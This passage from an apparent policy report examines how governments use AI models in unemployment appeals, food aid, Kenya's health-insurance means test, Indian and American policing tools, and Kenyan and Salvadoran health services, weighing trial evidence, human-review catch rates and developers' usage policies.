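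The adjudicators also did unusually good work without the tool, so it had less room to help. The reviewers preferred the questions adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to those the agency had originally sent in 56 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 26 per cent. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have been more expert than their peers, may have worked better without a backlog, or may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

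The model also beat the old questions when it worked alone, by 54 per cent to 31. An agency that compared the tool only with its own past performance, and then asked staff whether they liked it, would have concluded that it was a success. Nevada's claim of a 75 per cent cut relies on the same kind of comparison with the past. In Colorado, only the comparison with a group working without the tool showed that the improvement might have had nothing to do with AI.

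Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it, and the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared. The tool might therefore help new staff during a surge in claims, as Magesh and colleagues argue, but two people are too few to show whether it would.

### How many errors would get past a reviewer?

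Suppose a model drafts 1,000 appeal rulings and 10 per cent are wrong, the maximum Nevada's contract allowed. If referees catch a share *c* of the 100 wrong drafts, 100 × (1 − *c*) reach claimants.

| Share of wrong drafts that referees catch | Wrong rulings that reach claimants, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5 |
| 78% | 22 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 20% | 80 |
| 0% | 100 |

The 78 per cent comes from Colorado, where adjudicators used 22 per cent of the model's drafts without changing anything. If errors were spread evenly across the drafts, and adjudicators fixed every error in the drafts they edited, 22 of the 100 errors would remain. Either assumption could be wrong. The number would be lower if adjudicators mostly left the good drafts alone, as they probably did, and higher if they tidied some paragraphs without noticing errors such as a citation to the wrong statute.

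The Colorado adjudicators generally deferred little to the tool. They edited most drafts and threw out only 1 per cent entirely, and the reviewers judged that the edits improved the drafts. A Nevada referee is in a harder position because Nevada's tool proposes the ruling. The Colorado tool proposed questions, so a poor draft might delay a claimant somewhat, and changing it did not mean disagreeing with anyone. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll points out that the referee must second-guess a system the agency's director has publicly championed. A referee who keeps rejecting drafts also holds up a process designed for speed.

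Driscoll regards deference as a predictable response to polished, authoritative text. The column also mentions lawsuits against health insurers over automated denials, in which doctors' reviews averaged 1.2 seconds. At that speed, *c* must be close to zero. The Colorado case is evidence that staff don't always defer, at least when they have time and know that someone is recording their edits. Both findings could be right. If so, the catch rate in a real office would depend mostly on workload, which the agency controls, and it could fall without anyone changing the model or the rules.

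Reviewers can also make correct drafts wrong. If they catch 50 per cent of the wrong drafts but mistakenly reverse 2 per cent of the 900 correct ones, they add 18 wrong rulings, raising the total from 50 to 68.

Whether 68 is too many depends on how many appeals referees get wrong without the tool. If they get 5 per cent wrong, or 50 in 1,000, the tool has made things worse. If they get 10 per cent wrong, it has helped, and even referees who signed everything would do no more harm than before. Amy Perez, who worked on the Colorado trial, told Gizmodo that agencies should deploy such tools only after establishing that they are "as good as or better than a human".

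That standard may be lower than it sounds. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin et al., 2025) reports that in 2023 American agencies handled nearly half of food aid denials improperly or without adequate notice. It argues that agencies should have to measure whether people or machines pose the greater risk of a wrongful denial. Neither rate is public for Nevada's appeals. DETR could measure *c* quite cheaply by occasionally putting a draft with a known error into a referee's queue, checking whether the referee catches it, and withdrawing it before it becomes a ruling. A developer could ask for the result.

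### Food aid and Medicaid offices in 2026

Other states face financial pressure to do the same. A 2025 federal law makes states pay part of the cost of SNAP, the national food aid programme, based on how often they get payments wrong. In March 2026 an official at Michigan's health and human services department told state senators that staff could check only a few cases by hand, and that an AI "case reading tool" would scan every case before payment. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported that the tool runs on Vertex AI, the same Google service that Nevada uses.

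The department says that staff remain responsible for every decision and that the tool only flags discrepancies. This is probably safer than having the tool issue rulings, because it leaves more of the work to the caseworker. But the department told Michigan Advance that it informs applicants about "data matching and review processes", which few people would take to mean AI. Wrongful rejections also do not add to a state's error rate under the federal law. A caseworker may therefore cost the state money by ignoring a correct flag, but not by acting on a false one and turning away an eligible family, which weakens the protection that human review gives claimants.

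Michigan has been through this before, without a frontier developer. In 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that treated any discrepancy in a claimant's data as fraud, however small. It also averaged a worker's income instead of looking at individual pay packets, so that someone with uneven earnings could look like a liar. More than 40,000 people faced charges of misrepresentation within two years, and the agency demanded about five times what it had paid them. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent, some 20,500, involved no fraud. (Ho and colleagues apply the 93 per cent to all of the nearly 40,000 accusations they count, but as Michigan Advance describes the review, it covered only the 22,000.)

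A modern language model would probably interpret pay records better than MiDAS did. But the worst flaw in MiDAS was procedural, because a person would look at a case only if the claimant appealed. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, told Michigan Advance that even appeals did little good, because nobody could explain the system's findings to the judge. Usage policies that require a person to review adverse decisions before they take effect address the lack of human review. They would not have bound Michigan, because it was not using a model from a developer with such a policy.

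Elsewhere, states have more plans than results. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* lists chatbots that answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Florida's legislature included an AI check on food aid eligibility in its 2027 budget, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information for unemployment claims. Medicaid and SNAP, the federal food aid program, will impose stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, and states expect AI to do some of the extra work. Ho and colleagues report that one state agency boasted that its system "taught itself" the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. They regard most of these experiments as largely unexamined.

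A chatbot that gives general information carries less risk than a tool that drafts refusals. But if it wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, that person may never apply, so there will be no appeal to reveal the mistake. Amanda Renteria of Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, suggested to Axios that states try each tool in a few small counties and watch for sharp drops in the number of people who qualify. Such a drop would also appear in totals that an agency could share with a developer without revealing anyone's file.

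The large harms on record come from simpler software, such as MiDAS and an Arkansas algorithm that cut home care hours for thousands of Medicaid patients. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued over the Arkansas algorithm, found that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked. No one has documented harm on that scale from a frontier model in a welfare office. The newer systems may be better, or staff may be checking them properly, but harm may also have gone undetected. Lawsuits and an official audit revealed the harm in Michigan, and Nevada's tool has not yet been audited.

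### Kenya's means test

Since October 2024 Kenya has used what officials and reporters call AI to decide how much people pay for public health insurance. More than 80 per cent of Kenyan workers are in the informal sector and have no payslips or tax records, so the new Social Health Authority estimates their income. It asks what a household's walls and roof are made of, whether the toilet flushes, and who owns a radio or a bicycle. A model predicts the household's income from the answers, and the household pays 2.75 per cent of that figure.

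No frontier developer was involved. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, found that the model is a linear regression, which multiplies each of 43 variables by a fixed weight and adds the results. Economists have estimated poverty this way since the 1990s. The authority refused to disclose its formula until Kenya's ombudsman intervened, and then withheld the weights, so the journalists rebuilt the model from the 2021 household survey the authority had used. Their version may differ somewhat from the real one.

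The model overestimated the means of 80 per cent of the poorest households and underestimated those of most of the richest. Some of this error is inherent in the method. If two families have the same iron roof, radio and covered toilet, but one eats half as well as the other, the regression gives both the figure typical of such homes, so the poorer family pays too much and the richer one too little. The 43 variables accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in living standards in towns but only 46 per cent in the countryside. One elderly farming couple in the survey sometimes skipped meals and lived far below the poverty line. The model would have charged them more than two and a half times what they should pay.

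Just before the launch, a consultancy called IDinsight told the authority that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and relied on outdated data. In an interview with Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues for Africa Uncensored, David Khaoya, one of the first people to work on the system, said that the government had chosen to assess the wealthy correctly even if that meant overcharging the poor. He argued that a rich person whose bill is too low will never complain, whereas a poor person whose bill is too high has a reason to contest it. He is surely right about the rich, but his point about the poor assumes that a family short of food can work out that a formula is wrong and then challenge a government office over it.

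A developer's rules probably would not have changed any of this. A usage policy applies only to people who use the developer's model, and anyone can run a regression on a laptop without that model. Even if the authority had asked Claude to write the code, Anthropic's policy probably would not have applied to the premiums, because its high-risk rules exempt fixed formulas.

If Kenya had instead asked a frontier model to estimate each household's income, the usual requirement of human review would have achieved little. Reviewers would have had millions of households to get through, with the same answers about roofs and radios and no record of each family's real income. Each estimate would have looked reasonable. The fault shows up only when someone compares predictions with known living standards across thousands of homes, as the journalists did.

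A more useful rule would require the customer to run that comparison before launch, separately for the poorest households, and not to launch if those households fared badly. Microsoft's demand for thorough testing comes closest, but it sets no standard that a customer must meet. Kenya's officials had expert advice about the problem and went ahead anyway. Unlike the consultants, a developer could have refused to supply the model. The officials could then have gone back to the regression.

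## What has happened when police forces used these models?

At least two police tools have relied on OpenAI's models, whereas Kenya built its means test without a frontier developer. Detectives in the Indian state of Maharashtra use one of the tools to plan fraud investigations, and American officers use the other to turn body-camera recordings into written reports. Unlike a claimant, who at least gets a letter after losing a benefit, a suspect may never learn that software proposed a line of inquiry or wrote the first account of an arrest.

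### MahaCrimeOS AI in Maharashtra

MahaCrimeOS AI is an assistant for investigating cybercrime. CyberEye, a software company in Hyderabad, built the engine, and MARVEL, a company owned by the Maharashtra government, helped adapt it to police procedure. The assistant runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's Indian engineers also helped tailor the product, according to the company's *Maharashtra leads India’s AI-powered cybercrime fight* (2025).

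Lim's *A race against time*, an article on Microsoft's own news site, describes a bank clerk who lost more than 3 million rupees (about $34,000) to a fake share-trading app. The clerk gave police in Nagpur district screenshots, bank statements, phone numbers and the fake site's address. The police's AI system can extract details from such material, including handwritten notes in English, Hindi or Marathi, and sort them into a case file. Registering the complaint took 15 minutes.

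An "investigation copilot" then analyses the file and suggests what to do next. It can consult Indian criminal law and search public sources to link crimes and locate suspects. In a fraud case, the system can draft the officer's letters asking a bank to freeze an account or a phone company to provide call records. When the records arrive, the officer can ask the copilot how to proceed or accept its offer to analyse them.

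Officers describe large gains. Ashish Singh Thakur, who handled the clerk's case, told Lim that gathering the information took about a week instead of two or three months. Thakur now handles seven or eight cases a month, up from one. Police have recovered about 800,000 rupees of the clerk's money. Harssh Poddar, the police chief of Nagpur Rural, said some investigators used to "almost" freeze when given a cybercrime case and wait for senior colleagues to instruct them, but were now more confident.

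All this evidence comes from the tool's users, and a company that supplies the tool published their accounts. The users give no figures for false leads or wrongly frozen bank accounts. The time savings are plausible, since the clerk's money had passed through 40 to 50 banks, but some of them could have come from introducing a good template rather than from the language model. CyberEye's founder told Lim that police had previously lacked standard legal notices for requesting information from banks.

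Poddar heads the police force that piloted the tool and is also chief executive of MARVEL, the company that helped build it. Legal Service India reports that the MARVEL post comes with the job of police chief. Poddar told Indian Masterminds that a state-owned company avoids relying on privately designed tools, which could put sensitive government data at risk. Yet a private firm built this tool's engine, and Microsoft hosts it.

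There is little sign of outside supervision. Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Rolls Out Microsoft-Powered MahaCrimeOS AI to All 1,100 Police Stations* mentions safeguards for data security and governance without describing them. No independent evaluation of the tool appears to be public, and criticism of it is sparse. Legal Service India's *Maharashtra Introduces MARVEL* calls for audits and legal protections against unfair profiling, and suggests that public-interest lawsuits may follow. Deshpande and Anam, lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation, object that a different AI tool in the state lacks regulatory oversight and independent evaluation. A defendant could ask a court to examine how the copilot was used in their case, but would first have to find out that the police had used it.

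It is also unclear how far the tool has spread. Twenty-three police stations were using it when Microsoft's chief executive announced it in December 2025, though another Microsoft page gives the number as 25. Microsoft's press release called the expansion to all 1,100 stations "proposed", while Outlook Business treated it as settled. No public report appears to confirm that it has happened. In November 2026 the state's chief minister announced that another system was in development, to cover everything from the first complaint to the charge sheet, according to IANS's *Maha CM Fadnavis inaugurates high-tech facilities for Brihanmumbai Police Commissionerate* (2026).

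### Would the developers' rules allow it?

Microsoft's code of conduct applies first, because Maharashtra gets OpenAI's models through Azure. The code requires verifiable facts before AI may help assess someone's criminal risk. A victim's bank transfers are facts of that sort, so a tool that starts from a complaint and traces the victim's transfers is probably acceptable. A tool that searched public sources and picked out people nobody had complained about would be harder to defend.

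Microsoft's *Safeguarding Society with Visionary AI Leadership*, a page promoting the project, says that the system "profiles persons of interest" but does not explain what a profile contains. If a profile includes sensitive information that the model has inferred without the person's consent, Microsoft's code requires judicial oversight. Microsoft worked on the product, so it should be able to find out what the profiles contain.

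The profiling feature would matter even more under OpenAI's policy. Listing a suspect's known accounts and phone numbers is ordinary police work, but a profile that classified people by their behaviour or personal traits would break the policy. Neither company appears to have disclosed whether anyone sought OpenAI's approval for this use. The policy would also require human review to freeze an account, and an officer provides that, at least formally, by deciding to send the letter.

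The tool would probably violate Anthropic's policy because of its investigation copilot, though nothing suggests that the tool uses Claude. The policy bans suggestions about whether to investigate someone. Police could argue that the complaint has already settled that question and that the copilot advises only on how to proceed. But when the copilot recommends following up a new phone number, it is in effect suggesting that they investigate the number's owner. A version that only extracted text and drafted letters would be more likely to comply.

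### Draft One in the United States

Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that writes the narrative part of a police report. After an officer stops recording, software transcribes the audio. The officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and a language model drafts an account in the first person, with bracketed gaps for missing details. The tool uses the transcript but not the video, so a gesture nobody mentioned aloud should appear only if the officer adds it.

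*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) identified the model used in Axon's Draft One as OpenAI's GPT-4. EFF, a digital rights group, described it in July 2025 as a ChatGPT variant. But the May 2026 revision of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* does not name the model, so a police chief who relied on the guide could not work out which developer's usage policy applied.

Axon lets each police agency choose which safeguards to use. By default, its tool will not draft reports about felonies or arrests, but an agency can lift both restrictions. An agency can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words, or have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, that officers must delete before submitting the report. Deleting them shows that an officer has looked at the draft, but an officer who looks only for those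 sentences could still miss a wrong street name. New user roles do not include permission to watch recordings by default, so people in those roles can generate a draft from a transcript but cannot check it against the video.

Many agencies will struggle to choose these settings well. About three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers and therefore very few IT staff, according to FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

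Axon originally kept no copy of the model's draft, so the draft was lost once an officer pasted the text into another records system and closed the browser tab. EFF found a recorded discussion in which an Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Axon has since added an option to keep the draft, scheduled for release in December 2025. The option is off by default and saves only the first version, not the officer's later edits.

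### Does Draft One save time?

Axon promoted Draft One with an officer's claim that it cut report-writing time by 82 per cent. Adams and colleagues tested the tool in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. Forty-two patrol officers used it and 43 wrote reports as usual. The researchers measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

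The main estimate was that officers with Draft One took about 30 minutes less to submit a report. The margin of error was more than an hour either way, so this estimate is too imprecise to settle much by itself. Submission times vary widely, and a few very long ones can distort the average. When the researchers removed the longest 5 per cent, officers with the tool took about three minutes longer than those without it. On those figures, an average saving of more than about four minutes looks unlikely.

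Adams and colleagues suggest that officers already use templates, and that much of the work is entering details of people and property, which Draft One did not do for them. They studied one department using an early version of the tool, so results elsewhere might be better. But police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial without finding significant time savings. EFF reports that reviewing the drafts had used up some of the time officers saved. Nevada's appeals referees face the same trade-off between time saved on drafting and time spent on review.

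In a follow-up study of report quality by Adams and other researchers, 92 officers of sergeant's rank or above assessed 80 reports from the trial without knowing which ones involved AI. They did no better than chance at telling them apart. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile, according to Adams's summary for the ACLU, a civil liberties group. But they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22 per cent.

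The accuracy finding is only suggestive. Adams describes it as a measure of perceived accuracy, and with several separate ratings, one difference of this size could easily arise by chance. All six estimates favoured the conventional reports, but this is weaker support than it seems because ratings from the same reviewers tend to be correlated. The ACLU concludes that polished AI prose does not fool experienced managers. But even if the supervisors sensed that something was wrong, they approved the AI-assisted reports as often as the others.

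### Disclosure and retention laws

Utah was the first American state to regulate AI-written police reports. Since May 2025, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has required each report to include a disclaimer and its author to certify that they have checked it for accuracy. It does not require agencies to keep drafts.

California's *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring reports to name every AI program used and officers to sign to confirm the facts. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage they used. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted by Senator Arreguín's office, supported the law because, she said, police narratives too often "become the default truth".

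Keeping the first draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed, but the lawyer still can't always tell the officer's words from the model's. Draft One now invites officers to type or dictate extra details before it writes the draft. Axon logs that an officer did this but does not store what they typed or said. If the first draft contains a claim that is missing from the recording, the officer may have added it or the model may have invented it, and the saved draft does not show which. Axon could fix this by saving those details too.

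California also does not clearly require a report to identify the underlying model, so a report that names only Draft One might comply without showing a defendant that OpenAI or any other developer was involved.

No third state appears to have passed a law specifically on AI-written reports. A 2026 Utah bill would have made police agencies publish which safeguards they require, which they leave unused and which their staff can switch off. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), it passed the state Senate by 28 votes to none. The House returned it in March with no recorded vote in favour, so it seems to have died there.

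Prosecutors can act without waiting for a legislature. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI. In its memo, quoted by EFF, the office said it hoped such reports would become reliable in the near future. Police have a strong reason to comply because they need the prosecutor to bring their cases.

### How a suggestion becomes an officer's own work

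Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Most of the people who rely on it did not witness the incident, and it influences whether a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial and what plea bargain the defendant accepts.

Plausible errors in AI-written police reports are more dangerous than absurd ones. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* describes a report that claimed an officer in Heber City, Utah, had shape-shifted, an error too absurd to do much harm. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening, which a model might record as agreement or even a confession. An officer who reads the draft and remembers hearing "yeah" may sign it. The prosecutor would then have the officer's signed statement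 that the suspect made the admission, and the officer may sincerely repeat this in court.

A draft can also include details that the officer does not remember. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes a draft for Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma City police sergeant, that included a fact he did not remember hearing. This could be a benefit, because a recording can catch what an officer misses. But under Axon's default statement, the officer certifies that the report matches "my recollection". An officer in Gilmore's position must either delete something that may well be true or certify a memory that came from the draft. EFF also warns that an officer caught contradicting a report could blame the software, which would be hard to disprove without the original draft.

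Investigative leads that a model suggests are harder to trace back to it than sentences it writes. Suppose a copilot finds the same phone number in two fraud complaints and suggests following it up. The number belongs to a shopkeeper whom both victims happened to call. An officer requests the shopkeeper's call records, then asks a bank to freeze the shopkeeper's account. The file now contains two official letters and a set of call records, and the account is frozen. A prosecutor could easily take these as several signs that experienced police suspected the shopkeeper, when they all came from one suggestion that nobody examined closely.

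Inexperienced officers are probably the least likely to question such a suggestion. According to Poddar, MahaCrimeOS AI has given the most confidence to investigators who used to wait for a senior colleague's instructions. But a colleague could have explained the reasons for an instruction and been held responsible for it later.

The outcome of the case may not expose the mistake either. If police clear the shopkeeper, the file shows only a routine inquiry. If the copilot overlooks a lead that would have cleared a suspect, the file contains no record of the omission. Michigan's auditor could review 22,000 fraud findings because each was a recorded decision about a named person. An auditor of police leads would need a log of what the copilot suggested, what the officer accepted and why. Microsoft does not mention such a log in its public descriptions of MahaCrimeOS AI.

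Axon may be better placed to study its own tool's errors. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-assisted reports in 2024, an Axon representative told them the company tracked these reports internally, then exported the data. Axon also says one of its features compares AI drafts with final reports to learn an agency's preferred style. The same comparison could show which mistakes officers correct most often, and Axon could pass the totals to the model's developer.

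## What has happened when health services used these models?

Researchers have tested AI Consult, a tool for clinicians in Nairobi, on far more people than any of the welfare or police tools. Penda Health, a private chain of low-cost clinics, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with the tool in one study, but in the next, their patients did about equally well with or without it. El Salvador's government has put Google's Gemini into a national health app with about two million users and does not appear to have published a comparable test.

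### A second opinion in the clinic

Penda has 16 clinics and receives more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship, and who often has no senior doctor to consult. The officer types notes into an electronic record. Whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or prescription, the software sends GPT-4o the notes, without the patient's name, and instructions that summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines.

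The model replies with a colour and some advice. Green means no concerns, yellow displays a bell that the officer can ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before carrying on. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked a blood test that showed anaemia. The tool pointed this out, and the officer added anaemia to the diagnosis.

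At Penda the model checks the officer's work, unlike in Nevada, where a referee checks the model's draft. A Penda officer who ignores the model therefore gives the patient much the same care as before, but bad advice can still do harm if the officer follows it.

### The first study: fewer errors in the notes

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits and compares those handled by the 57 clinicians who had the tool with those handled by the 49 who didn't. OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits and look for errors. The doctors did not know which clinicians had the tool.

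For the first month, Penda offered clinicians some training but otherwise left them to get used to the tool. In March it began coaching them to act on the warnings. The table shows the reduction in each type of error with its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range in which the true figure plausibly lies.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
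| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

After coaching began, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. This implies that the doctors found a diagnostic error in about 35 per cent of visits without the tool and 29 per cent with it, and a treatment error in about 57 per cent without it and 49 per cent with it. These rates are high for a chain known for its quality programme, and the tool did not prevent most of the errors.

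The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. Pairs who read the same notes scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one, so it doesn't undermine the main result.

A bigger problem is that the doctors were judging notes, and the tool made the notes longer. By the end of the study, they were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. An officer who asked about a child's vomiting but didn't write down the answer would look the same as one who never asked. Some of the large improvement in history-taking may therefore be better record-keeping. This is a less convincing explanation for the fall in treatment errors, because a patient whose record listed the wrong drug was probably given it.

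OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and employed seven of the 18 authors. Most of the others worked for Penda.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8 per cent in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better (3.3 to 4.4), compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group (3.7 to 4.9). Chance could easily explain the difference, and about six in ten patients did not respond.

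### The second study: no clear change for patients

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They phoned the patients after three days and again after 14. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or similar facility, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases qualified, without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

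Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The confidence interval ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

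The raw figures lean slightly against the tool and the adjusted ones lean in its favour, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, in Kawangware, contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than others, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. The adjustment is sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves some caution.

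The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 10. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The panel of doctors, who read the records of 2,000 visits, did see better notes when officers used the tool. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74 per cent higher (28 to 136), and the odds for the treatment plan were 71 per cent higher (25 to 134). But the trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, used malaria drugs, or diagnosed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Officers with the tool classified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes, 50 per cent compared with 54. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had identified some of these patients as already having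 diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, since they tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72 per cent. Since most of the warnings were sound, most of these mistakes were presumably failures to take good advice. Penda's officers seem to have trusted their model too little, the opposite of what critics fear from Nevada's referees. Rules that require human review help with the 4 per cent of warnings that are bad, but they don't stop clinicians from disregarding good ones.

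Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized during the trial, and independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but they later acknowledge that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

### Why fewer errors may not show up as better health

In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, trial co-author Alastair Denniston points out that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. A cold, for example, goes away even if it is misdiagnosed.

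As a rough calculation, suppose a wrong diagnosis doubles a patient's chance of treatment failure, from 1.5 to 3 per cent. Using the first study's figures, the tool would reduce wrong diagnoses from about 345 to 290 per 1,000 patients. Those 55 fewer errors would prevent about 0.8 treatment failures (55 × 0.015), whereas the trial could reliably detect only a fall of ten or more per 1,000. Yet Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool would still spare some 330 people a treatment failure annually. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial measuring them might need more than 100,000 patients.

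Better care can also look worse in this kind of data. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3 per cent of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who received inappropriate ones. A patient who wanted an antibiotic and rightly didn't get one may well try a pharmacy. Some benefits, such as those from treating high blood pressure, also take longer than 14 days to appear.

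The tool may have influenced the trial's control group too. Enrolment began four days after the first study ended, so some officers who worked without the tool in the trial had probably used it shortly before. In the first study, officers with the tool gradually learned to avoid mistakes that would trigger a warning, and they might have kept those habits.

A less flattering explanation is that the tool improved what officers wrote more than the care they gave. The lack of any clear change in prescribing or in diagnosing high blood pressure fits this, though some of those comparisons involved few patients. The two studies don't show how much each explanation contributes. A developer that advertised only the reduction in errors would be giving health services the evidence least directly related to patients' health.

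### What Penda did to make the tool work

Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and already had a team that audited clinical quality. The first version of its tool gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda audited 100 of that version's replies, found none unsafe, and redesigned the tool to run in the background. After the launch, staff watched clinicians at every clinic and found that replies arrived too late to be useful. Engineers reduced the average delay to under three seconds.

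Even then, clinicians often didn't act on the warnings. At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the warnings. The share fell to 20 per cent after Penda appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, coached individuals, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. This work probably contributed a good deal to the improvement in the error table after February, though Penda had also been fixing the tool, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

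The extra checking took time in the first study, where the typical clinician spent 16.4 minutes with a patient when using the tool and 13.0 without it. In the later trial, both groups took about 11 minutes.

An ethics committee at Amref Health Africa, a health charity, approved both studies, as did county authorities and Kenya's national research commission. The health ministry also approved the first. Patients in the trial gave written consent, and an independent board could recommend stopping it if patients came to harm. However, Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit. Kenya's health insurance authority also launched a means test after consultants had called it unfair. The clinic chain and the researchers were responsible for many of the safeguards at Penda, and a different Kenyan institution with the same model might have had few of them.

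OpenAI supplied cloud credits and technical advice as well as money for the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. According to Agweyu and colleagues, Penda had chosen GPT-4o before OpenAI offered help.

### DoctorSV in El Salvador

El Salvador launched DoctorSV, a free health app, in November 2025. Patients describe their symptoms and speak to a doctor by video. *More care for all* (Gupta and Eddé, 2026), Google's own account of the project, says that Gemini takes notes, proposes diagnoses and treatments, and warns the doctor about serious risks. Patients then collect free medicines from a partner pharmacy.

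In April 2026 President Nayib Bukele announced a second phase for people with diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. The software uses questionnaires to find people at risk, orders laboratory tests, and follows up with patients who stop their treatment. Bukele said doctors would still conduct the consultations but "AI agents will be doing this separately and in parallel" (MercoPress, *Bukele bets on Google to build "world's best health system"*, 2026). A doctor sees the test results and makes the diagnosis, but it is less clear whether anyone checks the people for whom the software orders no tests.

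The app is much larger than Penda. Its managers reported 5.4 million consultations in the first year, with 3,300 doctors and two million registered users (Díaz Díaz, 2026, *DoctorSV acumuló 5,4 millones de consulta en El Salvador*). Google had reported more than 2.3 million users four months earlier, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

A $77 million loan pays for the app's purchases and medical staff, and CAF, a Latin American development bank, supports the project. Separately, El Salvador must spend at least $500 million on a wider seven-year alliance with Google, the details of which are confidential, according to Knobloch in *DoctorSV*. Alvarado and Reyes (2026), in *Bukele’s Close Friend Wins Contract in A.I. Health Experiment*, found that companies had three and a half hours to bid for a contract to store and dispense the app's medicines. A pharmacy chain run by a close friend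 of the president won it. The contract does not involve Gemini, but it suggests that the programme faces little scrutiny at home.

#### Where the 93 per cent comes from

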